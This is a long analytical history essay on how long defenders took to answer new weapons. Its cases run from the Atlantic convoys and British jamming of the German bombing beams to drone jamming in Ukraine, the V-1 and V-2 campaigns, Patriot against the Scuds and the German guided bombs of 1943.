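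Convoys also slowed the delivery of cargo, which makes the delay easier to defend. The American analysts studied coastal shipping in June 1943 and found that convoyed ships carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried alone, because they waited longer in port and sailed more slowly. Ships sailing alone would lose that advantage as U-boats sank them. If 4% of convoyed ships and 20% of lone ships were lost per month at sea, the convoyed fleet would carry more cargo per month after about three months, and more in total after six or seven. An admiral who counted only cargo and expected the U-boats to leave within half a year could reasonably have let ships sail alone. The calculation leaves out the crews, and nobody in early 1942 had good reason to expect a short war.

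### Closing the mid-Atlantic, 1939 to 1943

When war began in September 1939, Britain did not repeat the delay of 1917. The first convoy from Halifax sailed on 16 September. Germany had 57 submarines, 22 of them suitable for the Atlantic, and could keep an average of six on station, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, had said before the war that he would need 100 to defeat a worldwide convoy system.

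The U-boats then responded by attacking on the surface at night. British escorts relied on asdic, an early form of sonar, which detected submerged submarines at less than a mile and did not work against surfaced ones. A surfaced U-boat could also outrun most convoys. Waters says the Admiralty and Air Ministry took a year to realize what was happening, although U-boats had increasingly attacked this way in 1918. No staff history recorded the earlier attacks, because the Treasury had shut the navy's historical section in 1925 and the few officers it later allowed back never got past the events of 1916. The delay therefore came in recognizing the threat, the first stage of the lag, even though the necessary records already existed.

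Wolf packs made the problem worse. The first U-boat to find a convoy followed it without attacking and reported by radio, and headquarters sent others to join it. The battle that followed sometimes lasted several days. Between August 1942 and January 1943, 80 to 110 U-boats were operating in the North Atlantic. They sighted 44 of the 94 transatlantic convoys that the American analysts counted, and sank 117 of 3,647 ships, or 3.2%.

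Defenders did need new devices to answer these attacks. Radar could find a surfaced U-boat in the dark, and sets using waves a few centimeters long could detect something as small as a conning tower with an aerial that fit on an escort. Most escorts had radar in the battles of 1941 and 1942, but not all of it was this type. The packs depended on radio, so escorts and shore stations could take bearings on their signals and steer the convoy away or drive off the U-boat following it. Codebreakers read some of the German messages, and in late 1941 their work helped the Allies route most American-escorted convoys around the packs.

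Aircraft forced U-boats to dive, and a submerged U-boat was too slow to keep up with a convoy. The American analysts looked at days in late 1942 when U-boats were in contact with convoys, and compared those with air cover to those without. U-boats torpedoed 23 ships in 38 days with cover and 75 ships in 43 days without it, so the daily rate with cover was about a third as high. The packs were of similar size in both cases, so the aircraft probably caused most of the difference. In the middle of the Atlantic, however, convoys were beyond the range of most aircraft. Waters notes that convoys escorted by airships in 1917 and 1918 had been almost immune to attack, so the value of air escort was already known.

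In March 1943 the Allies were still short of escorts. When Convoy HX-229 reached its meeting point, none of its escorts were there, and its commodore had to sail on without them, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. That month Allied leaders suspended the dangerous convoys to Arctic Russia and cut the number of escorts assigned to the landings in North Africa. *Numbers are Essential*, a study of the spring battles, argues that these two decisions determined the outcome. According to the study, the freed ships enlarged the regular escort force and formed six support groups, which could go to any convoy under attack. Escort carriers, small ships that carried aircraft, also arrived, and two more squadrons of very-long-range aircraft joined the one already patrolling the North Atlantic. By May the Allies had routed the U-boat packs.

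The window lasted about 44 months if counted from September 1939, or about three years if counted from the summer of 1940, when Germany resumed operations in the Atlantic after the Norwegian campaign. Invention and production account for much more of it than they did in 1917 or on the American coast, since centimetric radar did not exist in 1939 and shipyards had to build the escorts and carriers. Adoption mattered most at the end, when moving warships that the Allies already had took effect in about two months. The Allies could probably have made some of those moves earlier, though this would have meant less support for Russia and the campaign in North Africa.

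## Counters that work on a signal: radio beams, jamming and drones

On dark nights in 1940, German bomber crews had as much trouble finding British cities as British fighter pilots had finding the bombers. The Germans partly solved their problem with radio signals from stations on the continent, and British engineers set out to interfere with them. The engineers' main tool was a radio transmitter, which a small workshop could build in weeks and alter when the signal changed, so this contest moved much faster than those over town walls, radar chains and escorts.

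### How a bomber follows a beam

The method came from an airport landing aid that the German company Lorenz developed in the early 1930s. A ground station sends two narrow beams that overlap slightly. One carries Morse dots and the other Morse dashes, timed so that the dots fill the gaps between the dashes. A pilot in the overlap hears a steady tone. He hears dots if he drifts to one side and dashes if he drifts to the other, so he knows which way to steer. For bombing, a second station sends a beam that crosses the first near the target, and the crew drop their bombs when they hear its steady tone.

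Any weapon that depends on an outside signal is open to interference. The signal has to reach the weapon over enemy territory, where the enemy can also pick it up, and the weapon's receiver will accept a false signal that is similar enough to the real one. A defender who understands the signal can drown it out, which is jamming, or send an imitation that misleads the weapon, which is deception. The British did both. *The Blitz*, a chapter of the Royal Air Force's official history, describes how they picked up the signals of German navigation beacons and retransmitted them from Britain, so that crews who took bearings on the beacons miscalculated their positions.

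### Knickebein

R. V. Jones, a young physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, worked out the first system from scraps of evidence. The CIA's annotated reprint of his 1947 lecture, *Scientific Intelligence*, lists them. Early in 1940 the British obtained a German document that referred to radio navigation for blind bombing. In March prisoners began to mention Knickebein, or "crooked leg". In June an intercepted message showed that a particular bomber corps could use it. That corps flew Heinkel 111s, and the British knew which radios those aircraft carried, so they could infer that the beams lay between 28 and 35 megahertz. The Germans had designed Knickebein to work with the landing receiver their bombers already had, which saved them from making a new set but let the British narrow their search to the frequencies it could receive.

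Some experts thought it impossible to guide bombers over England by radio beam. An authority on radio waves said that a short-wave beam would not bend far enough around the earth to reach them. According to a US National Security Agency account, one skeptic at a meeting with Churchill asked why German pilots would need a beam when British pilots managed without one. Churchill ordered a search flight anyway. On the night of 21 June, an aircraft carrying a type of receiver used by American police found a beam less than half a mile wide. It passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines.

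Alfred Price, a historian and former air force electronics officer, describes the British response in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). Engineers turned hospital heat-treatment sets into 150-watt jammers, then built a 500-watt jammer that sent extra dashes on the German frequencies. A pilot who steered away from the dashes kept hearing them after reaching the middle of the beam. A new jamming unit, No. 80 Wing, was ready two months after the search flight, at about the time the Germans began heavy night bombing in late August, so there was no window of vulnerability if the response is measured to the first counter.

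R. V. Jones said that the jammers upset the beams and that many bombs meant for London fell in open country. But German crewmen told Price that they could usually hear the beam through the jamming without much trouble. The German aerial, 315 feet across, concentrated its power toward the target, while the British jammers spread theirs in all directions. The jamming still showed the crews that the British knew where the beams were, and most refused to fly in them over enemy territory for fear that night fighters would be waiting. The British had sent fighters along the beams a few times but shot nothing down. Price rejects the popular story that the British deliberately "bent" the beams, though *The Blitz* describes equipment for broadening them or adding a false crossing point.

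### X-Gerät and the Coventry jammers

In the autumn of 1940, decrypted messages and other evidence showed that one German unit, Kampfgruppe 100, was using a more precise system called X-Gerät, or "X apparatus". It worked at 66 to 75 megahertz, where an aerial of a given size can form a narrower beam. Three other beams crossed the approach beam before the target, the last two about 10 and 5 kilometers short of the point where the bombs had to fall. The crew started a clock at the 10-kilometer beam and flew on to the 5-kilometer beam. If that took 67 seconds, the clock released the bombs 67 seconds later. The measured time reflected the bomber's speed over the ground, including the effect of any head or tail wind.

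The British could also deceive the system through its clock. If they could lay a false beam 1 kilometer after the 10-kilometer one, the clock would measure the time for 1 kilometer and release the bombs 1 kilometer later, 8 kilometers short. This was very hard to do because the Germans learned to leave the real beams off until the last moment. Kampfgruppe 100's beam expert told Price that his stations also switched on decoy beams early to give the British something to jam. The Germans had planned for jamming when they designed X-Gerät.

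The first few British jammers for X-Gerät entered service in mid-November, just before the raid on Coventry on the night of the 14th. Decrypted orders had led the Air Ministry to list Coventry among three likely targets, and one jammer stood on the bombers' route to the city, but it had no effect. The X-Gerät signal carried an audible tone, and the filter in the German receiver passed only 2,000 hertz. The British had measured the tone wrongly and set their jammer to 1,500 hertz, the tone Knickebein used, so the filter removed it. Analysts found the mistake when they examined the receiver from a Kampfgruppe 100 aircraft that had crashed in England that month.

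The error probably did less to destroy Coventry than its fame suggests. According to the official history on ibiblio, the Germans scarcely needed the beams because bright moonlight showed them the city. Price adds that Coventry had many old timbered buildings and weak gun defenses. German airmen in the main force doubted that the 13 marking aircraft made much difference.

R. V. Jones dated the effective counter to January 1941, about two months after Coventry. Price had once accepted this, since no British city afterward suffered damage as concentrated as Coventry's. Then he met half a dozen of Kampfgruppe 100's former radio operators, and none of them remembered hearing British dashes. Memories half a century old are weak evidence, but the unit's raid reports support them. Price found only four occasions of effective jamming, one in December, one in March and two in May. He attributes the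 poorer results of the later raids to darker nights, bad weather, targets that burned less easily and the small number of marking aircraft. If he is right, January 1941 is when the British had a working jammer, but there is no clear date on which jamming reduced German accuracy.

The contest resumed in 1942, when the Germans bombed historic English towns using X-Gerät signals that carried a tone too high to hear. Intelligence gave about six weeks' warning, and No. 80 Wing added the same tone to its jammers. It was ordered not to transmit until listening stations had confirmed the change, but the stations' receivers could not pick up the tone properly. Once engineers had corrected the receivers and jamming began, the share of bombs on target fell from 50% to 13%. The delay was an adoption lag, because the modified jammers had been ready before the raids.

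### Y-Gerät

The last of the three systems, Y-Gerät, used a single beam and measured the bomber's distance along it. A ground station sent a signal, a radio set in the bomber returned it, and the station timed the round trip, which took about 1.7 thousandths of a second when the bomber was 250 kilometers away. A ground controller then told the crew when to drop their bombs.

The British had a clue to this method before the bombing began. In November 1939 an anonymous German sent their naval attaché in Oslo a report on new weapons, which mentioned experiments with measuring range in this way. Many people in London thought the report was a plant, but R. V. Jones trusted it. His colleagues picked up the bomber's reply and rebroadcast it from the BBC's idle television transmitter in north London, which corrupted the timing. A false delay of one ten-thousandth of a second makes the bomber appear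 15 kilometers from its true position. They started at low power and raised it gradually, so that the Germans would at first blame their own equipment.

Jones said the Germans found Y-Gerät jammed the first time they relied on it to mark a target, early in 1941. According to the more cautious official history, the British had some chance of countering Y-Gerät if the right station received the transmissions strongly enough.

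### Why the counters took weeks or months

| | Knickebein | X-Gerät | Y-Gerät |
|---|---|---|---|
| First British evidence | Early 1940 | Autumn 1940 | November 1939 |
| Germans begin to rely on it in raids on Britain | Late August 1940 | Mid-November 1940, for marking targets | Early 1941 |
| First working jammer, by R. V. Jones's account | August 1940 | Around the end of 1940 | Before first serious use |
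| Window on those dates | None | About two months | None |

The windows did not shrink steadily from one system to the next, but all were short compared with those in the earlier cases. One reason is that the British had an organization whose job was to find new signals. By the autumn of 1940 the same few people were reading decrypts, questioning prisoners and planning search flights. The German raids also brought them evidence. R. V. Jones recalled a steady stream of prisoners, documents and equipment from crashed aircraft, and said that finding out about German defenses later in the war was harder because he had no such supply.

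The jammers were also easy to adapt. After Coventry, engineers had to change the tone that an existing transmitter sent, while a town with the wrong kind of wall had to build a new one. A few jammers could interfere with a signal that a whole bomber force depended on, and No. 80 Wing needed only about 180 men and women at first.

Each night's raid gave the British new evidence of what was working, whereas a navy that lost a few ships a week did not get evidence that often. But the British often misread theirs, because jamming, cloud, poor marking and frightened crews all scattered the bombs in much the same way. The evidence helped British engineers quickly find out what the Germans were sending, but it showed much less reliably whether jamming had reduced the damage.

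### Radio-controlled drones in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine also depended at first on a radio signal that could be jammed. The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer near the target can cut the link because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 meters from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is 400 times as strong as the pilot's.

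In the first year after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, drone units on both sides relied heavily on commercial quadcopters that used a standard frequency. *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, a July 2026 explainer by the Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that operators of the Mavic, a popular Chinese model, got software for changing frequency a few months after jamming began. A defender can respond by jamming more frequencies, but this divides the jammer's power, so a 100-watt jammer covering ten channels puts 10 watts into each.

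Long-range drones usually fly a programmed route by satellite navigation, so they have no pilot's link to cut. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia made its navigation receivers more resistant to jamming. Electronic warfare units then switched to sending the receivers false coordinates or corrupted data. Meduza reports that jamming never fully suppressed satellite navigation, and that designers added equipment to counter false coordinates.

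Fiber-optic drones appeared in 2024. Each unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries video and commands as light, so defenders have no radio signal to jam or detect. Drone makers then added machine vision, which Kostiuk and colleagues treat as the main change of 2025. People still decide whether to kill, but once the pilot picks a target, software keeps the drone on course for the last stretch, where a jammer near the target is strongest.

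Kostiuk and colleagues describe electronic warfare as a continuous contest that front-line units still fight, so their claim that the fiber-optic drone made it obsolete goes too far. Meduza calls jamming an important part of any defense because drones that avoid it cost much more.

Defenders have nevertheless moved toward shooting drones down or ramming them. By mid-2025 Ukraine was fielding interceptor drones that use onboard software to home in on their targets. Russia's Yolka, a small interceptor, destroys drones by colliding with them. Both steer partly by camera, so they too depend on a signal, in this case light. The Yolka reportedly performs worse when launched toward the sun.

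### What "a few weeks" measures

Commentators often say that a new drone or jammer in Ukraine works for only a few weeks before the other side adapts. The claim could refer to any of three different intervals.

A cycle of a few weeks is most plausible for the arrival of a new variant. A workshop can change a frequency or rewrite software quickly, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that front-line units often innovated faster than official procurement could respond. But the Mavic software in Meduza's example took months, and larger changes have taken even longer. Kostiuk and colleagues divide four years of drone development into eight phases, an average of six months each, and about two years separated the first year of jamming from the fiber-optic drone. The average is only a rough guide, because analysts choose where each phase begins and ends, but it is much longer than a few weeks.

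A new variant then has to reach units along the front, which takes production and training. Suppose a workshop designs a jam-resistant radio in three weeks, but the army needs 40,000 of them and factories can make 5,000 a month. The last unit gets its radios more than eight months after design work began.

The vulnerability window closes only when drones become less effective. Finding that date would require regular counts of hits per hundred drones launched, with records of which drones and defenses were in use. The dates when jammers and fiber-optic drones appeared are not enough. Price's work on the beams gives reason for caution, because British officials took the poorer raids that followed a change to their jammers as a sign that the change had worked.

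### Short cycles and an open window

Each side can adapt quickly while the defender's position barely improves. Let *D* be the time a defender takes to answer each new variant, and *A* the time the attacker then takes to replace it. The share of time in which the attacker has a working variant is

*D* / (*D* + *A*).

If each side takes six weeks to answer the other's latest change, the attacker has the advantage half the time. The same is true if both take three weeks. Suppose that 40% of drones hit their targets when the defense has no answer and 10% when it has one. The average is 25% in both cases. If only the defender speeds up to three weeks, the attacker has the advantage a third of the time and the average falls to 20%.

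An observer in one sector would see the hit rate jump between 40% and 10% every few weeks, and could truthfully report that the defenders kept catching up. But if sectors change over at different times, the rate for the whole front stays near 25%. If the window counts as closed when the hit rate falls to 15%, it keeps closing and reopening in each sector but never closes for the whole front.

The contest over the German beams did not become such a cycle, because the Germans had only three systems and sent most of their bombers east in 1941. Drone builders have far more ways to respond. They can get parts from a huge civilian market, and their drones use thousands of separate radio links, so a defender has no single signal to attack.

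### Whether defenses are working

In Meduza's view, no army has yet found a general answer to small drones. Radar is almost useless against FPV drones, and soldiers detect them mainly with cameras or their own eyes and ears. A gunner may see one for a second or less. Neither army in Ukraine can mass troops in the open, and advancing a hundred meters can take days or weeks of preparation.

Kostiuk and colleagues are more hopeful, especially about the rear. They describe how Ukraine combined listening devices and other passive sensors, mobile gun teams and cheap interceptor drones into a layered defense that can withstand mass attacks at a cost much closer to the attacker's than in 2022. At the front, they credit interceptors and simpler measures such as improvised armor and small-arms fire.

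The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The drones that attack trenches have little in common with those that fly hundreds of kilometers to a power station, so a defense can work against one kind and fail against the other. Meduza also points out that conventional air defense and tank protection don't stop every threat either, and armies still find them worth having. Armies have had some success against reconnaissance drones, which they can find by radar and hit with interceptors. That matters because many attack drones depend on reconnaissance drones to find targets.

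The accounts also differ in how they define success. A defense that stops most of a night's long-range drones may still let enough through to damage a refinery. Soldiers in basements and fortifications are fairly safe from small drones, whose warheads are too light for hardened targets, but they cannot advance from there. Like the masked gunners of 1917, they can survive the weapon but cannot do much of their job.

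Russia's defense minister, Andrei Belousov, has promised a layered system covering the whole country by November 2026. Ukraine built its own system on the same principles, but Meduza judged in July that Ukraine still could not protect its troops or its rear.

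## Weapons that could not be intercepted: the V-2 beside the V-1

In 1944 Germany attacked London with two new missiles that British intelligence had known about for months. By late August the defenders were shooting down most of the V-1s, which were small pilotless jet aircraft. They never shot down a V-2, a rocket that carried about the same weight of explosive. The attacker, the target and the defenders were the same in both campaigns, which makes the pair close to a controlled experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the Germans sent about 100 V-1s a day in the summer of 1944, from ramps in France, but only a few V-2s a day, mostly from the Netherlands after they had lost France.

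### Two kinds of flight

Hill (1948), the air marshal who ran the defense, reports in his official dispatch, *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*, that the V-1 left its ramp at about 200 miles an hour, crossed the English coast at 340 and reached about 400 over London. It flew at only 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Coastal radar could give at best six minutes' warning before the V-1 reached the coast, and the missile took five more minutes to cover the 30 miles to the guns south of London.

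A V-2's engine burned for about a minute, and then the rocket coasted like a thrown stone. The launch sites near The Hague were about 200 miles from London. Without air resistance, a stone thrown that far at 45 degrees would start at about 4,000 miles an hour, climb to 50 miles, a quarter of the distance, and land after a little over four minutes. The real rocket was somewhat slower and took about five minutes.

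| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | About 400 mph | About 3,500 mph |
| Greatest height | 2,000–3,000 feet | More than 50 miles |
| Flight time to London | 20–25 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Best possible warning | About 11 minutes before the gun belt | A minute or two before impact |

A fast fighter could catch a V-1 and a gun could hit it, but no fighter could reach a V-2. An anti-aircraft shell took ten seconds or more to climb to 20,000 feet, and the falling rocket covered about five miles in that time.

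### The first month of the V-1

The defenders began preparing six months before the first V-1 arrived. In December 1943 Allied bombers started attacking the launch sites in northern France, and Hill drafted a plan that combined fighters, guns, searchlights and balloons. The final version was ready in March. The Germans built simpler launch sites, which the Allies largely left alone. Four V-1s came down in England on 13 June 1944 and killed six people. The main attack began on the night of 15 June, and in the next 24 hours 144 V-1s crossed the coast and 73 reached London. The planners had allowed 18 to 25 days to move the guns and balloons into place, but the crews did it in five.

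About half the V-1s that crossed the coast in the first month still reached London. Fighters accounted for 883 of the 1,192 V-1s destroyed by 13 July. Only the newest types were fast enough to catch them, so mechanics removed the fighters' armor, stripped off the paint and polished the metal to gain up to 30 miles an hour. Pilots who fired from closer than 200 yards risked blowing themselves up, and exploding V-1s badly damaged 18 fighters in the first six weeks.

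The guns did poorly, partly because the Air Ministry had expected the bombs to fly at 6,000 feet or higher. They flew lower, but still too high for light guns, and they crossed the view of the heavy guns too quickly for crews who had to turn the barrels by hand. Pilots chasing bombs also strayed into the gunfire. Hill noticed growing distrust between pilots and gunners, and on 10 July he decided to keep fighters out of the gun belt altogether.

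### Moving the guns

The planners had put the guns in the hills south of London because they expected the Germans to jam their radar, but by June bombing had destroyed most of the German jammers. On 13 July a staff officer, Air Commodore G. H. Ambler, proposed moving all the guns to the coast. Radar would work better there because there would be fewer ground echoes, and most of the bombs would fall into the sea. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, had independently reached much the same conclusion. Hill agreed that afternoon, without asking the Air Ministry, because men were already building permanent gun positions inland. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July.

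The new position also suited three devices that reached the gunners that summer. An American radar set, the SCR-584, could lock on to a target and follow it automatically. A gun-aiming computer, or predictor, used the radar's measurements to work out where the bomb would be when the shell arrived. A V-1 flying at 350 miles an hour covered almost a mile in ten seconds, so if the shell took that long to arrive, a gunner who aimed at the bomb itself would miss by almost a mile. The third device, the proximity fuze, set off the shell when it came close to the target. It contained a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and it detonated the shell when the echo from the aircraft grew strong enough. An ordinary time fuze went off at a set moment, and with a shell traveling at 2,000 feet a second, an error of a tenth of a second put the burst 200 feet from the target. Gunners could not use proximity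 fuzes inland because shells that missed might explode near people and houses.

In the first six days after the move, 204 of the 473 bombs that came within range reached London, a worse result than in the last week of the old system. Hill writes that the fighters, which now had less room, lost more effectiveness than the guns gained. In the following week, a little more than a quarter of the bombs got through. *Flying Bomb Attacks*, a newspaper report of October 1944, gives figures from Duncan Sandys, who chaired the government's committee on the V-1, showing that the guns shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week after the move and 74% in the last. On 28 August the defenders brought down 90 of 97 bombs, and four reached London.

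The percentages below are calculated from the totals in Hill's dispatch.

| Period | V-1s that came within range | Shot down | Reached London | Guns' share of those shot down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June – 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 42% | 43% | 21% |
| 16 July – 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 59% | 28% | 54% |
| 16 September 1944 – 14 January 1945 | 638 | 63% | 11% | 82% |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 73% | 10% | 96% |

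The window lasted about six weeks if it closed when only about a quarter of the bombs reached London, and about ten weeks if it closed at one in ten. The share reaching London overstates the defenders' progress after September, because the Germans were then launching V-1s from aircraft, and many of those missed the city on their own. Of the 638 bombs in the third row, 168 neither reached London nor were brought down by the defenses.

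Launching from aircraft also let the Germans attack from new directions. On Christmas Eve 1944 about 50 bombers launched V-1s toward Manchester, where there was no gun belt. All 30 bombs that came within range crossed the coast, and the raid killed 37 people. The Germans did not repeat the raid, but Hill thought a series of them would have had some success because he could not put guns along the whole east coast.

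The six or ten weeks are a poor measure of how long the counter took to invent, because the V-1 was an aircraft and defenders could use four years of work on shooting down aircraft against it. American engineers had been working on the proximity fuze, based on a British idea, since 1940, and the US Navy first used it in combat in January 1943. Engineers had designed the radar and the predictor for ordinary aircraft. Hill had been waiting for the radar and the predictor since February, and when they began to arrive in late June, crews still had to train while fighting. If Germany had attacked in January 1944, as it had intended, the guns would not have had the fuze, the radar or the predictor.

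### No answer to the V-2

The defenders had longer warning of the V-2 than of the V-1. A report received soon after the war began mentioned a long-range rocket, and agents described test flights in late 1942. But British ordnance experts imagined a rocket of 70 or 80 tons with a ten-ton warhead, and intelligence officers wasted much effort looking for its giant launchers. A crew could in fact launch the V-2 from a small slab of concrete. The rocket's true size became clear only in August 1944. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the British official history, describes how Polish agents gathered fragments of test rockets and their leader cycled about 200 miles with some of them to meet an Allied aircraft. Another rocket had come down in Sweden. From this evidence R. V. Jones, who had worked out the German bombing beams in 1940, put the weight at about 12 tons and the warhead at one ton.

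On 6 September the vice-chiefs of staff concluded that London need no longer expect rocket attacks, because Allied armies were overrunning the launch areas in France and Belgium. Two days later a V-2 fell at Chiswick, in west London, and killed three people.

Jamming had worked against the German beams, so the air force sent aircraft to find and jam the V-2's guidance signals. Most V-2s had no signals to jam because they steered themselves with instruments inside the rocket. Only some used a radio beam to hold their direction or a signal to control their range.

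Public warnings were impractical because radar missed some launches and detected other rockets that never reached London. The government did warn the operators of the Underground, so that they could close floodgates in the tunnels under the Thames. From January 1945 they received 228 warnings, of which only eight were false, and only three rockets fell on London without one. But many of the rockets that prompted the other warnings never reached the capital, so a public alarm would often have sent people to shelter for nothing.

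Attacking the launch crews was the only way to reduce the number of rockets. Calculations from radar and sound placed a launch site to within a mile or two at best, and interpreters who examined nearly 100,000 photographs of the western Netherlands found no launch sites at all. Dutch resistance members, who could see and hear the launches, were far more useful. Fighter-bombers attacked woods and parks around The Hague, and after 38 attacks on one wood on 21 and 22 February 1945, only one rocket reached Britain in about two and a half days. The crews then moved. On 3 March medium bombers attacking the same wood misjudged the wind, and many of their bombs fell a mile away on a crowded Dutch district. Fighter-bombers flew more sorties in March than in the previous four months combined, yet only two fewer rockets reached London than in February.

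General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, wanted to fire a barrage into the rocket's predicted path so that shell fragments would hit it. In December 1944 his staff estimated that 150 shells would have one chance in fifty of destroying a rocket. Charles Ellis, a scientist advising the government, put the chance at one in a hundred, and Watson-Watt at one in a thousand. In March a panel of scientists raised the estimate to as much as one in thirty, with 400 shells per rocket, but the chiefs of staff refused a trial because they thought so small a chance did not justify the risk to public morale.

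A rough calculation supports them. During the campaign 518 rockets fell on London, and each killed about five people on average. If the guns had stopped one rocket in thirty, they would have stopped about 17 and saved roughly 85 lives, while firing more than 200,000 shells over the city. At Pile's original odds they would have stopped about ten. Falling shell fragments would also have killed some people.

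The last V-2 landed on 27 March 1945, and the launch crews withdrew to Germany, chiefly to avoid capture. The window was still open after 200 days, so its length can only be recorded as at least six and a half months. Hill argued that a larger rocket campaign would have been easier to stop, because the Germans would have had to store rockets and fuel in big depots, which heavy bombers could destroy. That is plausible, since raids on V-1 depots had twice temporarily reduced launches, but the defenders never had to test it. By his account, the V-2's inaccuracy and the small number launched limited the damage more than anything the defenders did.

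The V-1 had the shorter window but killed more people. Hill's totals imply about 6,200 deaths in Britain from the V-1 and about 2,700 from the V-2. The Germans launched nearly eight times as many V-1s as V-2s, according to *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, another part of the official history, and most of the V-1 deaths came before the guns became effective. On average, each V-2 launched killed more than three times as many people as each V-1 and took about twenty times as much effort to build.

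### Patriot and the Scuds

Engineers first intercepted ballistic missiles, which like the V-2 coast for most of their flight, in tests. In March 1961, sixteen and a half years after the V-2 hit Chiswick, a Soviet interceptor destroyed the warhead of a medium-range missile. In July 1962 an American Nike Zeus passed close enough to an intercontinental missile's warhead to have destroyed it with a nuclear explosion. The United States decided in 1963 not to deploy Nike Zeus, partly because its radars could not tell warheads from decoys.

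The first large test in combat came in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. American crews tried to intercept them with Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile adapted for the purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, reported 33 hits out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush reported 41 out of 42. Soon after the war the Army claimed 45 out of 47, according to Slate's *Patriot Games* (2003).

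These numbers fell as people checked them. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reports that by April 1992 the Army had cut its claim to 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. A defense specialist at the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the Army's 1991 data would support only one destroyed warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, a report by Congress's auditors, found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence, such as radar tracks showing that a Patriot had come close, in another 16%.

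Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video evidence on the effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, examined news footage of 33 attempts to hit a Scud, about 38% of the total, and found many clear misses. Patriot's defenders replied that Lewis and Postol's criteria made failure almost certain. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed the Army's studies alongside the video analysis and found "an absolute contradiction" involving the Army's scores.

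Nobody could determine the Patriot's exact kill rate against Scuds because the evidence was so poor. A Patriot's computer could record a probable kill even if the Patriot had exploded too far from the Scud to harm it. The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success, though many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea. Some Scuds broke up as they fell because the Iraqis had lengthened them badly, so a crew might have fired at a piece of fuel tank while the warhead fell elsewhere. The auditors' 9% includes only well-documented kills and is not an estimate of the total, but it is still far too low to support the claims made during the war.

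One Scud got through because of a software error. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that it hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people and wounding 98. The Patriot computer had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. Programmers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

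### Interception since 1991

Later interceptors destroy a warhead by hitting it directly, which engineers call hit-to-kill, rather than with fragments. If the two meet at 3 kilometers a second, each kilogram of the interceptor carries about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The interceptor therefore needs little or no explosive, but it must steer itself into an object about a meter wide. In the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, the new Patriot PAC-3 reportedly stopped four of six missiles fired at Kuwait. Slate withheld judgment because the 1991 figures had proved unreliable.

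Since 2024 defenders have faced much larger attacks. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, including about 120 ballistic missiles, and the Israeli military said it and its allies had stopped 99%. American officials said about half the ballistic missiles had failed on their own, and most of the weapons were drones and cruise missiles, which fly through the air as the V-1 did. The 99% therefore does not measure how well the defenders stopped ballistic missiles. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and independent analysts using satellite photographs counted some 30 impacts at a single Israeli air base. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 over twelve days, and Israel put its success rate at 86%, not counting missiles that the defenders let fall on open ground.

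A good interception rate may not last, even if the attacker builds no new kind of missile. After Russia changed how its short-range Iskander missiles maneuver in their final seconds, Ukraine's reported interception rate against ballistic missiles dropped from more than a third in August 2025 to less than a tenth in September.

Long-range missiles are harder to stop because their warheads spend about 20 minutes in space. With no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, a metal-coated balloon can follow the same path as a warhead. An attacker can hide a warhead among dozens of these decoys, or put the warhead inside a balloon too. The atmosphere strips the balloons away as they fall, but by then little time is left. A warhead that enters the atmosphere 100 kilometers up at 7 kilometers a second, on a path sloping at 23 degrees, reaches the ground in about 37 seconds. If a radar needs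 ten of those seconds to pick it out, an interceptor that averages 2 kilometers a second can cover at most 54 kilometers before the warhead lands, so a defender would need a battery near every city.

The United States tries to hit long-range warheads in space. Its interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests, most of them under conditions the testers arranged in advance. No country has ever fired an intercontinental missile in war, so there is no combat record to compare with those tests.

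## Counters available but not installed or switched on: anti-ship missiles

Ships have had some defense against guided weapons since a few months after Germany first used them in 1943. Several of the worst losses since then happened because the ship carried no such defense or its crew did not use it.

### The guided bombs of 1943

In August 1943 German bombers began attacking ships with two radio-guided weapons. A crewman watched a flare on the weapon's tail and steered it by sending signals that moved its control surfaces. The Hs 293, a rocket-boosted glide bomb, was meant for lightly armored ships, and one sank HMS *Egret* two days after the first attack, according to the National WWII Museum. The Fritz X weighed over 3,000 pounds. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German "Fritz X" Guided Bomb* reports that from 20,000 feet, above the most effective anti-aircraft fire, it could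 penetrate about 28 inches of armor. On 9 September Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, which was on its way to surrender to the Allies.

Both weapons used the same radio-control system (Cox 2018, *Fritz X*, a US Navy history), so one type of jammer could work against both. By the landing at Anzio in January 1944, three American escorts carried jammers, each operated by three army radio technicians. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that one ship's set did not work against the bombs. The other two sets worked, and one of the ships carrying them was always off the beachhead. Even so, a bomb hit the British destroyer *Jervis* on 23 January, and bombs later hit more ships.

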